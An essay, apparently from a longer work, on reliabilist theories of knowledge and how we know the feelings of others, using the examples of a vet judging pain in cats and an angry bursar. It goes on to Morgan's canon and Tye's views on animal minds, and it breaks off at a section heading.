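Still, requiring a probability of 1 seems too strong for faces. Even when half of a vet's patients are in pain, a pained face raises the probability of pain only to 0.87, so the face alone doesn't carry the information that a cat is in pain. The same difficulty arises with people, who can fake anger or hide it. Dretske foresaw the general complaint that, because our senses are fallible, this requirement would leave us knowing very little.

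Dretske answered that we calculate probabilities against a background that we treat as fixed. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, its wiring could change, or a prankster could interfere with it. Engineers who call the voltmeter a noiseless channel treat the spring and wiring as stable, although they have not shown that these events are impossible. They ask how the reading varies with the voltage under those conditions. If every logical possibility counted, no instrument would carry information about anything. He called the stable background the "channel conditions" and assigned a probability of 0 to departures from them.

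This reply, like his remarks about the empty warehouse, lets a vet ignore the sceptic's suggestion that a cat is an automaton, but not the possibility that it is sedated or frightened, because she regularly meets cats that are. She can't turn 0.87 into 1 by declaring that these cases don't count. Dretske's example of twins supports this. You cannot know that Jimmy has come home by seeing him come through the door if it could have been his twin Johnny, even if Johnny is rarely home so early.

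If the vet also reads the cat's chart, strokes the cat to see whether it is merely frightened, and looks again twenty minutes later, the probability of pain given all that she knows may be 1. This would be hard to confirm by counting errors. If researchers scored a hundred calm, unsedated, pain-free cats and found no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be 3 per cent, since a method with that rate would produce no errors in a hundred cats about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). To be confident that the link has no exceptions, they would have to understand how pain alters the face and what else can alter it. Dretske's condition may therefore hold without anyone being in a position to say so.

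His reply also limits what a vet can learn from a cat's face, though he does not draw this consequence for animals. If she treats it as fixed that cats can feel pain, the probability that cats are sentient is 1 before she looks at any cat. Under the second half of Dretske's definition, no face can then carry the information that cats are sentient, only information about which feelings this cat has. For the same reason, a biologist cannot use such a sign to find out whether bees feel anything.

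### The zebra and the painted mule

Although pain entails sentience, Dretske's definition seems to allow a vet to have the information that a cat is in pain without having the information that it is sentient. Dretske had accepted results of this kind since *Epistemic Operators* (1970), where he described a father at the zoo who tells his son that the striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" are zebras. The father seems to know this. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has painted to look like zebras. But it is less clear that he knows they are not painted mules, because he hasn't checked and painted mules would look the same to him.

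The sceptic's argument depends on closure, the principle that if a person knows one thing, and knows that another follows from it, then the person knows the other thing too. The father knows that zebras are not mules. So if he does not know that the animals are not painted mules, closure implies that he does not know that they are zebras. G. E. Moore used closure against the sceptic, arguing that since we know the ordinary fact, we must also know that the sceptic's hypothesis is false. Dretske rejected closure. In his view, the father knows that the animals are zebras because he can exclude the relevant alternatives, such as that they are giraffes or ordinary mules. He need not exclude the possibility that they are painted mules, because it is not a relevant alternative, but he doesn't thereby know that the animals are not painted mules.

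Dretske compared "knows that" with "it is strange that" to make the rejection of closure plausible. If tomatoes were growing in an apple tree, that would be strange. It would follow that physical objects were growing in the tree, which is not strange. Dretske thought that knowing carries over to more of a claim's consequences than strangeness does, but not to all of them, and that sceptics exploit the exceptions.

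If he is right, a vet may know that a cat is in pain without knowing that it isn't an automaton with a cat's face. This is hard to accept because pain is a feeling, and it would be very odd to say, "I know that the cat is in pain, but I don't know whether it feels anything." Stine (1976) agreed that the painted mule possibility is irrelevant in a normal zoo, but kept closure. On her view, the father knows both that the animals are zebras and that they aren't painted mules. He needs no evidence against the second possibility because nobody has reason to take it seriously. A vet would likewise know that cats are not automata. Stine avoids the odd sentence, but only by allowing people to know substantial facts for which they have no particular evidence.

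### Goldman on telling things apart

In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) uses an example to show how a person's surroundings can make an alternative relevant. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming what they pass. He sees a barn in full view and says that it is a barn. We would normally say that he knows this. But suppose that, unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at a real barn. Most people would now deny that he knows it is a barn, although his eyesight, his evidence and the barn are the same as before. According to Goldman, the facades make it a relevant possibility that Henry is looking at a facade, and he could not have told a facade from a real barn.

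A vet could be in a position like Henry's. She starts work at a clinic where her colleagues have just sedated every cat but one without telling her. She happens to look first at the unsedated cat, whose pain shows in its face. Her belief that it is in pain is true, and unlike in the case of the cat with the inflamed bladder, the pain did cause the face she saw. But the sedated cats have similar faces, so she would have formed the same belief about any of them. By Goldman's standard she does not know that the cat is in pain.

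Goldman first proposed that a person knows something by perception if it is true, the person believes it, and there is no relevant alternative in which it would be false and the person would still believe it. He then saw that this was too strict. Suppose Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar would mistake a wolf for a dog. He still knows that the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf looks nothing like a dachshund. Goldman therefore counted only alternatives that would produce the same belief through a similar appearance. Similarly, a vet might mistake Persian cats' flat muzzles for a sign of pain and still know that a long-nosed tabby with flattened ears is in pain.

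The account does not require people to know how they tell things apart. Sam can tell Judy from her twin Trudy without being able to say what feature he goes by. Some vets were presumably good at recognising pain in cats' faces long before anyone published a list of five features. But the ability must have developed in a suitable way. Goldman imagined that Sam cannot tell the twins apart until a blow to the head makes him associate Judy with a mole over her left eye, on the same day that Judy happens to develop one. Goldman doubted that Sam would then know that he was seeing Judy, and admitted that he could not say exactly what a suitable history would be.

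Goldman did not claim to have refuted scepticism. He considered two views of which alternatives count as relevant. On the first, the person's circumstances settle the matter. On the second, the word "know" is less precise, and which alternatives count depends partly on the speaker, who may take the evil demon seriously just after a lecture on Descartes. Goldman was attracted to the second view but remained officially neutral. The second view allows the sceptic to say that the automaton is relevant whenever someone mentions it. The most one can say in reply is that mentioning a possibility does not make it more likely.

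### Process reliabilism and the share of true beliefs

In 1979 Goldman turned from knowledge to justification. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. Wishful thinking and guesswork produce many false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly true ones. The share of true beliefs need not be 100 per cent, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it must be considerably more than half. Goldman left the threshold vague because our concept of justification is vague.

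Beliefs that rest on other beliefs need a further condition. A beginner using the face scale sees that a cat's ears have rotated and its eyes have narrowed, and infers that it is in pain. Her conclusion is justified if her beliefs about the ears and eyes are justified and the inference is conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly leads from true premises to true conclusions. A false belief can meet this condition, though it cannot meet Armstrong's or Dretske's. The condition also does not guarantee that a true belief is knowledge. The vet with the secretly sedated cat used a method that usually works and was right, but she didn't know.

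The reliability of judging a cat's pain from its face depends on where the vet does it. At routine check-ups where one cat in twenty is in pain, only 26 per cent of her beliefs that a cat is in pain are true, on the 2019 figures. If we also count her beliefs that a cat is not in pain, 87 per cent of the beliefs she forms this way are true. Process reliabilists have to say which figure matters. The lower one seems right for a vet who has just concluded that a cat is in pain, since it would be strange to justify that conclusion by her success with cats that looked well.

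A person can also have a high share of true beliefs without looking at the evidence. A vet who assumes that every cat at a check-up is free of pain will be right 95 per cent of the time, more often than one who reads faces. If she knows how rare pain is among these cats, she may well be justified in believing that the next one is not in pain. But she doesn't know that it isn't, because she would have believed the same if it had been. Tang describes a similar case, a weather forecaster who knows that it rains in Bali on 70 per cent of days and announces a 0.7 probability of rain every morning without looking at the sky. Tang requires that a credence match the probability given the grounds it is based on, and that no fuller grounds the person has would give a different figure. A vet who bases a credence of 0.87 on a cat's face and ignores a note in its chart about sedation fails the second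 requirement.

### Reliable processes and reliable signs

The reliability of a process depends on how many of the beliefs it produces are true, whereas a sign is reliable if it appears only when the fact obtains. A poor judge can therefore have an excellent sign. Dretske imagined someone so gullible that he would believe there were three elephants in your back garden if anyone told him so. If he goes outside and sees them, he knows they are there, even though he would have believed it just as easily on somebody's word. Similarly, a vet who believes every owner who says that a cat is in pain may still know that a cat is in pain when she has good evidence of her own.

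A belief can also be reliable without being based on any sign of the fact. In a footnote to a 2003 paper, quoted in the MIT seminar handout *Perception* (2015), Dretske argued that such a belief is not knowledge. Some physical conditions are necessary for life, and so for believing anything. Suppose someone believes on a hunch that her cells contain water. She can't be wrong, because without that water she would not be alive to believe it, but this alone does not make her belief knowledge. Dretske concluded that knowledge requires grounds that reliably indicate the fact. In perception, the grounds are the experience itself, so a dog that sees a cat has them without being able to give a reason.

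The example is a problem for Armstrong's account as it stands. It is a law of nature that anyone who is alive and believes that her cells contain water is right, and being alive is not too specific a property. So the belief is as reliable as a perfect thermometer's reading. Process reliabilism does a little better, because guessing is generally unreliable, but only if we classify the process as guessing rather than as guessing about the conditions of life.

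### Tracking and safety

Two other conditions depend on what would have happened in other situations, rather than on the share of beliefs that are true. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) states both in terms of "nearest possible worlds", the situations most similar to the actual one. Robert Nozick's tracking condition, from 1981, requires that the person not believe the claim in the nearest situations where it is false and they use the same method to decide about it. The safety condition, which later philosophers proposed, requires that the claim be true in the nearest situations where the person believes it by the same method. Nozick also required that the person believe the claim in slightly different situations where it was still true, which resembles requiring a high hit rate as well as a low false-alarm rate.

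The vet's belief that a cat is in pain can easily meet both conditions. If the cat had not been in pain, probably because an earlier dose of painkiller had worked, its face would have been relaxed and she would not have thought it was in pain. So her belief tracks the truth. It is also safe if, in similar situations where she sees such a face, the cat is in pain. In the clinic full of sedated cats, her belief is not safe, because she could easily have seen a similar face on a cat that was not in pain.

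The tracking and safety conditions give different results for the claim that cats are sentient. If cats were automata, their faces would look the same and the vet would still believe they were sentient. Her belief does not track the truth, so on Nozick's view she does not know that cats are sentient, even though she knows that this cat is in pain. Like Dretske, Nozick accepted such results and rejected closure. But if cats are sentient, a situation in which none of them feels anything is very remote, so her belief is safe. Defenders of safety can therefore say that she knows both things. Graham and Pedersen report that Dretske preferred to understand his own requirement as tracking, but they think safety is the better reading, partly because it does not require giving up closure.

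But safety may be too easy to achieve. Suppose that bees are sentient. This is presumably a stable fact, so someone who believes it because of a dream has a belief that could not easily have been false. Yet she plainly doesn't know it. Some defenders reply that the method must also avoid false beliefs about similar questions, and dreams could just as easily have convinced her that daisies are sentient. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* also discusses lotteries. It claims that someone who believes a ticket will lose because its chance of losing is 99.99 per cent has a true, reliable and safe belief that is not knowledge. The tracking condition explains why it isn't knowledge, since the person would still have believed that the ticket would lose if it had been going to win. Whether the belief is safe is debatable, because a win would have taken only a slightly different draw.

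### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Armstrong and Dretske required a connection between belief and fact that has no exceptions, which made them nearly as strict as Descartes on this point. Unlike him, they did not require the knower to be able to tell that the connection holds. Goldman's process reliabilism does not require this either, and it allows the process that produces the belief to fail sometimes.

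All these accounts therefore conflict with the principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. Suppose a vet recognised pain in cats' faces in 2010, nine years before the face scale appeared. If her method was good enough for knowledge, she knew that certain cats were in pain. To know that she knew this, she would have needed a reliably formed belief that her belief was connected to the fact in the right way. Looking at the cats could not give her that, and she might never have thought about her method. She could have learned how good it was from a study comparing her judgments with some other measure of pain, but she would have known about the cats before anyone did the study. Dretske wanted his account to allow that frogs, rats and his dog could know things, though they presumably have no beliefs about knowledge.

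The sceptic often relies on the principle without stating it. He asks the vet how she knows that her method is reliable, and when she can't answer without trusting her senses or her past experience of cats, he concludes that she doesn't know that the cat is in pain. Without the principle, this doesn't follow, because she may know that the cat is in pain without being able to show that she knows. Critics think that this sets too low a standard for knowledge, and have imagined reliable clairvoyants with no reason to trust their powers, and a demon's victims, whose reasons for their beliefs are as good as ours.

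Rejecting the principle shows only that the vet has knowledge if cats feel pain and her judgments depend on that pain in the right way. A sceptic can accept this and ask whether those conditions hold. In *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, Papineau accepts that ordinary people need not know that they know, but thinks that anyone who claims that a method yields knowledge can fairly be asked to support the claim. He would let them use their normal methods to do so, since nobody can investigate anything without using some method. A researcher who publishes a pain scale has to show that it works, while a vet on her rounds can leave that to others.

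## Knowing what other people feel

People read one another's faces all day without a published scale, and few could say how they do it. McNeill's *Expressions, Looks and Others’ Minds* remarks that someone who can tell that a friend is angry may have to admit that "there was just something about her". Yet people are good at this. You can sometimes tell that only one of two colleagues is really angry, even when they behave in much the same way. Before reliabilism, most philosophers who wrote about other minds looked for reasons that could support such judgments.

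### Analogy, explanation and criteria

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of the argument from analogy in 1865. He argued that each of us knows from our own case that feelings follow from states of the body and cause behaviour. Other people have similar bodies and behave in similar ways, so they presumably have feelings too.

Critics object that Mill generalises from a single case, and that nobody can check the conclusion. If you find a book in one parcel and guess that a similar parcel also contains one, you can open the second parcel to check, but you can't check another mind this way. As A. J. Ayer noted, even telepathy would not help, because any experience I had would be mine. Alec Hyslop has defended arguing from one case, on the principle that like causes have like effects. If a certain state of my body causes pain in me, the same state should cause pain in you. But a chemist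 can generalise from the melting point of one sample of gold only because she already has reason to think that samples of gold are alike, and the sceptic doubts that people are alike in this respect.

Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we believe in other minds, as physicists believe in electrons, because they best explain what we observe. He considered the rival explanations that God works other people like puppets, that only my behaviour has mental causes, and that other people's minds are nothing like mine, and found them all implausible. This argument doesn't depend on generalising from my own case. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Melnyk objected that bodily movements alone would not justify anyone in believing in feelings, and that we also have to draw on what we know from our own case. The argument would then still rely partly on Mill's analogy between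 ourselves and others.

Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected the picture of feelings as hidden causes. He distinguished symptoms, which we use in forming hypotheses, from criteria, which are part of how a word is used. On this view, someone who learns the word "pain" learns that groaning and clutching a wound are grounds for applying it. Crispin Wright took criteria to be defeasible, meaning that further evidence can overturn a judgment based on them. If Tom meets the criteria for pain and you know of no evidence against it, you may reasonably claim that he is in pain, although he may be pretending. John McDowell objected that you can't know that Tom is in pain if your grounds leave open that he isn't. He therefore held that a person who pretends only seems to meet the criteria, and that someone who really meets them is in pain. His view also has a difficulty, because an onlooker may be unable to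 tell whether someone meets the criteria or only seems to.

### Seeing that someone is angry

Reliabilists don't need to find an argument that an onlooker could give for a belief about what someone else feels. Eilan's *On Knowing I am Not Alone in the Universe* discusses an example from the philosopher Quassim Cassam. At a college meeting, a colleague harshly criticizes the plans of the bursar, who looks after the college's money. You look at the bursar, see his flushed face, twitching hands and set jaw, and know that he is furious. Cassam says you know this because you can see that he is furious.

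Cassam was drawing on Dretske (1973), in *Perception and other minds*, who argued that we can see that someone is angry even though we cannot see the anger. People doubt this, he thought, because they confuse what is visible with what we can know by looking. You can see that a metal rod is hot from its glow without seeing the heat, and you can see that someone is wealthy without seeing the wealth. Dretske compared seeing a thing to stepping on a bug, which you can do without having any idea what it is. Seeing *that* something is so involves a belief. In Cassam's example, you see that the bursar is angry if four conditions hold:

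1. You see the bursar.
2. He is angry.
3. The conditions are such that he would not look the way he looks now unless he were angry.
4. Believing that the conditions are like this, you take him to be angry.

The third condition makes the bursar's look a reliable indicator of his anger. It concerns this man in this room, so it doesn't matter if other people flush when they are embarrassed. Dretske accepted that the same behaviour may indicate anger to a man's wife but not to a stranger. The fourth condition is stricter than Armstrong's account, since you must have some belief about the conditions, but you don't have to know that this belief is true. Cassam thinks you need that knowledge only to know that you know.

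Dretske claimed that he knew his wife was angry in the same way that he knew her jaw was set. McNeill disagrees. In earlier work he argued that saying you saw that the bursar was angry does not fully explain how you know, because it can be true in two ways. You may have seen his face and hands and inferred the anger from them, or you may have seen the anger itself, without inference. Since Dretske held that anger is invisible, it seems he must accept that he inferred his wife's anger, though McNeill allows that Dretske's paper can be read in other ways. McNeill tentatively defends the view that we sometimes see people's emotions. He points out that we can notice at once the anger that a smile is meant to hide, which is hard to explain if we learn about feelings only from the expressions that communicate them.

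In *Other Minds Are Neither Seen Nor Inferred*, Westfall agrees with Dretske that anger does not appear in visual experience, but he thinks that the experience of a face can justify the belief that someone is angry without support from any other belief. He uses this to explain why philosophers' intuitions conflict. Some notice that we do not infer that the person is angry, and others notice that we do not see the anger.

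The answer also depends on what "inference" means. It can mean conscious reasoning, which you did not do at the meeting, or any mental processing that psychologists could model as inference. Gomes observes in *Perception, Evidence, and Our Expressive Knowledge of Others' Minds* that much of ordinary vision is inference in the second sense. On Goldman's process reliabilism, the requirements depend on whether your belief rests on another one, such as that the bursar is scowling, but you could meet them either way without being able to describe the step. So McNeill's argument counts against Dretske's claim that reading anger is just like seeing a set jaw, but not against the claim that you know the bursar is angry.

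### Pretence and poker faces

The bursar might be faking his rage to make the others at the meeting back down. Whether you have to rule this out depends on where you are and whom you are looking at, just as Henry's knowledge of the barn depended on whether there were facades nearby. If the bursar has never faked anger, pretence is not a relevant alternative, and you can know that he is angry without ruling it out. If he fakes it at most budget meetings, you don't know that he is angry even when he is, unless you can tell his real anger from his pretence.

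McNeill describes a parent who shouts and bares his teeth to make his children play further from a busy road, though he feels only concern. A neighbour who sees this from a window and believes the parent is angry is wrong. If the parent often does this, then even when he really is angry, the neighbour doesn't know it. The parent's wife may know, because she can hear when his anger is real or because she saw what caused it, such as a ball going through the greenhouse.

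Pretence stops working if it becomes too common. McNeill illustrates this with the hoverfly, a harmless insect with the yellow and black stripes of a wasp. The stripes protect hoverflies because stripes like these usually belong to something that stings. If all the bees and wasps disappeared, the stripes would no longer be a warning. Similarly, if people feigned anger much more often than they felt it, scowls would stop frightening anyone and there would be little point in feigning anger. This is a reason to think that angry faces are fairly reliable signs of anger, though it doesn't show how reliable, and it assumes that some people really are angry.

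Someone with a poker face feels anger without showing it, which lowers the hit rate, whereas pretending to be angry raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bursar is reserved and scowls on 30 per cent of the occasions when he is angry and on 1 per cent of those when he is not. The dean is theatrical and scowls on 95 per cent of the occasions when she is angry and on 20 per cent of the others. Each is angry on one occasion in ten.

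| | Bursar (reserved) | Dean (theatrical) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of anger, given a scowl | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Probability of anger, given no scowl | 0.07 | 0.007 |

A scowl from the bursar is much stronger evidence than one from the dean, although he usually hides his anger. Without a scowl, it is the other way round. Ten times as many of the bursar's calm faces conceal anger, so you may know that the dean is not angry when you wouldn't know it of him. Dretske's third condition concerns only false alarms. A poker face therefore doesn't prevent you from knowing that someone is angry on the rare occasions when it slips, but it does prevent you from knowing that he is calm. (Even 0.77 is not enough for Dretske. To meet his condition, you would need to know more than that the bursar scowled, as you do if you have just watched someone ruin his plans.)

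### The automaton

A scowling bursar might be an automaton that feels nothing. Dretske's *The Case against Closure* (2014) explains why you can know that he is angry without being able to rule this out. If a working meter's pointer stands at 5, it indicates that the quantity is 5 units. It does not indicate that the meter isn't misrepresenting 2 units as 5, because a meter with that fault would give the same reading. Looking harder at the pointer would not reveal the fault. In the same way, Dretske says, none of our ways of finding out what people feel lets us find out that they are not "mindless zombies".

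His third condition gives this result, as tracking did for the claim that cats are sentient. If the bursar were not angry, he would look bored, but if he were an automaton acting angry, he would look exactly as he does now.

Suppose that, before you look, there is a one in a million chance that the bursar is an automaton that will now act angry, and that such an automaton is certain to scowl. The overall probability of a scowl is about 0.039. When he scowls, the probability that he is angry rises from 0.1 to 0.77, but the probability that he is an automaton acting angry also rises, to about 26 in a million. The scowl is therefore evidence for anger and, very slightly, for the automaton. You may still be confident that he is not an automaton, but only because you were confident before he scowled. Dretske anticipated this reply and thought it begs the question, because anyone who calls such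 deception improbable relies on beliefs about the world that the sceptic disputes.

### The dispute over closure

Closure is the principle that you know whatever you know to follow from other things you know. You know that if the bursar is angry, he isn't an automaton without feelings. So if you know that he is angry but don't know that he isn't such an automaton, closure fails.

Dretske admits that closure could survive even though you can't learn from the scowl that the bursar isn't an automaton, because you might know this by some other means. At a party you can see that there is wine left in a bottle but not that it isn't coloured water, which you may know from having tasted it. Dretske argues that there is nothing like the taste in the case of other minds. The bursar may tell you afterwards that he was livid, but an automaton would tell you so too. Dretske concludes that we must either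 accept scepticism or give up closure, unless we simply declare that people know such things without any way of finding them out, which he calls "verbal hocus pocus".

He grants that it would be ridiculous to say "I know that he is angry, but I don't know that he isn't a machine that feels nothing". But a ridiculous sentence can be true. If a refrigerator contains only air, it is ridiculous but true to say "The refrigerator is empty, but it has lots of things in it". The air molecules, like the light bulbs in the empty warehouse, don't normally count when we call something empty.

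In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly adds that such sentences sound better when they are about someone else. His wife reads on a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour and goes to get coffee. He then asks the ticket agent whether the timetable has changed, and learns that it hasn't. If asked, he would say that his wife knows when the train leaves, though he wouldn't say that she knows the timetable hasn't changed. The example is persuasive because he has checked, but nobody has checked whether the bursar is an automaton, so nobody is in a position to say the corresponding thing about you.

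John Hawthorne's reply, printed alongside Dretske's essay, shows how much else has to go if closure does. He uses a glass of wine, but the argument runs in the same way for anger:

1. You know that the bursar is angry.
2. "He is angry" is equivalent to "He is angry, and he is not an automaton that merely acts angry".
3. If you know something, you can come to know anything you recognise as equivalent to it.
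4. If you know that two things are both so, you can come to know each of them.

Therefore you can come to know that the bursar is not an automaton that merely acts angry. Dretske has no reason to reject the third premise, since if the bursar would have his look only if the first claim were true, he would also have it only if the equivalent claim were true. Dretske has to reject the fourth premise, which is very hard. Alspector-Kelly points out that Dretske had accepted it in 1970, which made his original account inconsistent. Hawthorne considers this a significant problem but not a refutation.

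Dretske thought that we cannot learn "heavyweight" philosophical claims, such as that there are physical objects, by looking into a cookie jar. Hawthorne objected that if there were no physical objects in the jar, it would not look as though there were cookies in it, so the look of the jar does indicate that a heavyweight claim is true. The same is true of minds. If the bursar felt nothing just now, he would most likely have fainted, and he would not be glaring across the table. By Dretske's test, you can therefore know that he feels something, but you still can't know that he isn't a glaring automaton that feels nothing. This combination is hardly easier to accept than the one we started with.

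Other philosophers think Dretske has things in the wrong order. *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others Minds* (2025) discusses Nathalie Duddington, who argued in 1919 that we perceive other minds as directly as we perceive tables. She held that we can know that another mind is there while knowing little about what it is thinking or feeling, much as we can see a table without seeing its atoms. This fits ordinary experience, since if you sat opposite a stranger with an unreadable face, you would be surer that he has a mind than of what is in it. Eilan agrees that we know others exist, but doubts that we know this by observation. She thinks that you can see a sad person by looking at someone only if you already have the idea of another point of view like your own, and that we do not get this idea from perception alone.

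### Keeping closure

Reliabilists who want to keep closure have to explain how you know that the bursar is not an automaton. Cassam thinks that by seeing what others feel you can come to know that they have feelings. Goldman's process reliabilism seems to support this, because deduction never leads from a truth to a falsehood. If a reliable process gives you the belief that the bursar is angry, and you deduce that he isn't an automaton acting angry, your conclusion is justified. But this is a poor way to learn that he isn't, because you would have reached the same conclusion whatever you saw. If he had not scowled, he would not have been acting angry, so he would not have been an automaton acting angry.

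You could instead rely on background information. Nobody can yet build a robot that passes for a human at close quarters, and the bursar presumably had parents and has been to the dentist. This is good evidence that he isn't a robot, but it doesn't help rule out a zombie that matches him nerve for nerve, because the zombie would have the same history.

If the bursar isn't a zombie, your belief that he isn't one is safe, but it would be safe whatever you based it on, like the belief about bees that came from a dream. Wright thinks we are entitled to trust, without evidence, whatever our inquiries presuppose. He acknowledges, though, that if you have no evidence that the bursar isn't an automaton, any risk that he is one is also a risk that he isn't angry.

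Contextualists hold that the standard for knowledge varies with the conversation. On their view, you know both that someone is in pain and that she is not an automaton until somebody raises the possibility of automata, and then you know neither. Dretske objected that this would make philosophers who worry about such possibilities the most ignorant people in the world. It would be strange if a doctor stopped knowing that her patients were in pain whenever someone suggested that they might be automata.

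Background information is enough for you to know that the bursar isn't a robot, so that possibility doesn't threaten closure. The possibility that he is a zombie is harder for reliabilists. They have to either accept that you can know without evidence that he isn't one, or reject closure. Accepting knowledge without evidence seems the better option, since rejecting closure also means rejecting Hawthorne's fourth premise. On either option, you still know that the bursar is angry.

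### "If our signs are reliable"

As with the vet, the reliabilist's answer about the bursar is conditional. You know that he is angry if his look depends on his anger in the right way. Barry Stroud complained that such answers do not give philosophers what they wanted. Stroud (1984), in *Naturalized Epistemology*, describes the traditional project as a judgment on "all our knowledge of the world all at once", made from a detached position. Someone in that position may not use any of the knowledge she is assessing, so she can never establish that the reliabilist's condition is met. In a later paper, Stroud suggested that however much we learned about human knowledge, we might never reach a satisfying philosophical understanding of how it is possible, a view he could hold while accepting that you know the bursar is angry.

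Reliabilists can reply that a person can know that the condition is met. If you reliably believe that you read faces well, you know that too. Richard Fumerton found this reply pathetic. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote, in a passage that Pritchard quotes. Alspector-Kelly's example of coloured cards shows what worried him. Someone looks at a thousand cards, notes each time that the card looks red and is red, or looks blue and is blue, and concludes that her colour vision is excellent. She could do the same with a thousand faces. Each step seems sound, but she has learnt nothing about her reliability, because she would have judged herself right every time however unreliable she was.

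One response is to reject Stroud's standard. Pérez Chico reads Stroud's exchange with the reliabilist Ernest Sosa as a disagreement about what counts as success in epistemology, with the argument about circularity as a by-product. Sosa aims at reliable, competently formed belief, while Stroud wants a first-person understanding that does not presuppose what it explains. Papineau points out that nobody can investigate anything without using some method, and reliabilists can fairly add that no theory could therefore give Stroud what he wants. Fernández Vargas nevertheless argues that the conditional position is a special problem for externalists like Sosa, who can say only that if perception is reliable, they are justified in trusting it.

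Whether the "if" matters depends on which doubt you have. If you have the thin doubt, that the bursar may be pretending or merely hot, you can check whether the condition holds. You can ask him the next day, or learn from his wife that he came home and kicked the bin. These checks also rely on perception, but unlike the woman with the cards, you could find out that you were wrong. He might laugh and say that he always does that at budget meetings. People discover such mistakes throughout their lives and get better at reading faces as a result.

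If your doubt is whether he feels anything at all, no answer could be unwelcome in that way, because a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing, would also have gone home and kicked the bin. A reliabilist can say that if he has feelings, you may know a good deal about them, and that failing to rule out that he is a zombie is no reason to think you don't. But she can't give you a test that he would have failed if he were one.

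## Carrying signs of feeling from people to animals

You can ask the bursar the next day whether he was really angry. A dog, a fish or a bee can't tell you what it feels, so you have to rely on signs that people first learned to read in one another. A sign can be reliable within one range of cases and useless outside it. A mercury thermometer works well on an ordinary winter's day, but mercury freezes at about −39 °C, and below that the reading no longer depends on the temperature.

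Signs of feeling that are reliable in people can fail in other species in two ways. A fish cannot scream, so even if fish feel pain, the hit rate of screaming is zero. And a bee might pull away from a hot surface whether or not it felt anything, in which case the false-alarm rate of pulling away would be as high as the hit rate. We therefore can't learn the rates in another species by measuring them in people.

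### Morgan's kitchen clock

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan held that we learn about other minds by a "doubly inductive process". A psychologist observes her own consciousness and works out general laws about it. She also looks for regularities in what other people and animals do. She then interprets their behaviour in terms of her own experience, the only experience she knows at first hand. Morgan thought people who claim to explain animals "in the most natural manner" do the same without noticing, because they explain a dog's actions as they would explain a neighbour's.

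Morgan illustrated the risk with an intelligent chronometer that studies other timepieces. It opens some, finds works just like its own, and infers that their minds are like its own too. In others it finds cruder works that follow the same principles, and infers simpler minds of the same general kind. Then it opens a kitchen clock, which has weights and a pendulum instead of a spring and a balance wheel, and declines to give an opinion. The matching timepieces stand for other people, the cruder ones for other vertebrates, and the kitchen clock for insects, crustaceans and molluscs. Morgan was convinced that ants and bees learn from experience, but he still confined his book to the higher vertebrates.

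An opponent could say that bees and people live in the same world and so need similar minds to cope with it. Morgan replied that they also need bodies to cope with it, and their bodies are very different.

Morgan is best known for his canon, the rule that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. He did not base the canon on a preference for simple explanations, though many people read it that way. He thought that crediting an animal with reason was often the simpler explanation, just as it is simpler to suppose that the Colorado canyon opened in a sudden rift than that a river wore it away. He defended the canon by arguing that higher faculties evolve out of lower ones, so an animal may not have reached the higher ones yet. He also allowed the higher explanation where independent evidence shows that the animal has the higher faculty.

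Morgan's canon makes us less likely to credit an animal with a faculty it lacks, but more likely to deny it one it has. For this reason Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, found the canon unjustified as it stood, and thought Morgan's evolutionary defence of it failed. He has since changed his mind about the defence. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, point out that Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty accounts for everything an animal does, the higher one would apparently have brought it no advantage. They don't defend the canon itself.

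It is unclear what Morgan's canon implies about pain. He wrote it to choose between mental faculties, such as reasoning and learning by association. Reasoning ranks above association, but a felt pain need not rank above an unfelt reflex in the same way. A biologist who wants to use the canon to deny that crabs feel pain must first argue that feeling evolved late and is advanced, but it may be old and simple.

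### Like effects, like causes

The philosopher Michael Tye starts from the opposite presumption. In *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, a review of Tye's 2017 book of that name, Colin Klein explains that Tye takes his rule from Newton, who held that we should as far as possible assign the same causes to effects of the same kind. If pain makes people guard an injured limb, and a dog guards an injured limb, we should prefer the hypothesis that the dog is in pain to the hypothesis that it isn't. We should give up this preference if we have a defeater, which is a reason to think the usual inference fails in this case.

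Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Michael Tye, August 24, 2016* (2016) mentions a possible defeater for attributing feelings to fish, which is that they have no neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. Tye answers that some children born with almost no cortex still seem to feel a good deal. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson, in a survey of work on animal consciousness, suspects that other brain cells had taken over the cortex's job in these children. If so, the children don't show that a brain can feel without something doing that job. But nobody performed autopsies, so his suggestion is also unconfirmed.

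Klein mainly worries that Tye's rule doesn't determine which effects are alike. Bees and crabs react less to threats after a dose of morphine, but the drug may have relieved their pain or may only have made them sluggish. Some insects tear off a trapped limb, which looks like indifference to injury, but an insect's damaged casing does not regrow, so it has little reason to protect a badly damaged leg even if the leg hurts.

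Klein also asks whether a defeater should make us agnostic or make us deny that the animal feels anything. Likelihood ratios suggest that this depends on the defeater. If a vet learns that a colleague has sedated a cat, the sedation explains the cat's expression whether or not it is in pain. The likelihood ratio for the expression falls to 1, and the vet should return to the probability of pain she started with. She should go below that only on evidence that is more likely if the animal feels nothing than if it feels something. The lack of a neocortex might be such evidence, but only if we have reason to think that feeling requires one.

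### When shared ancestry helps

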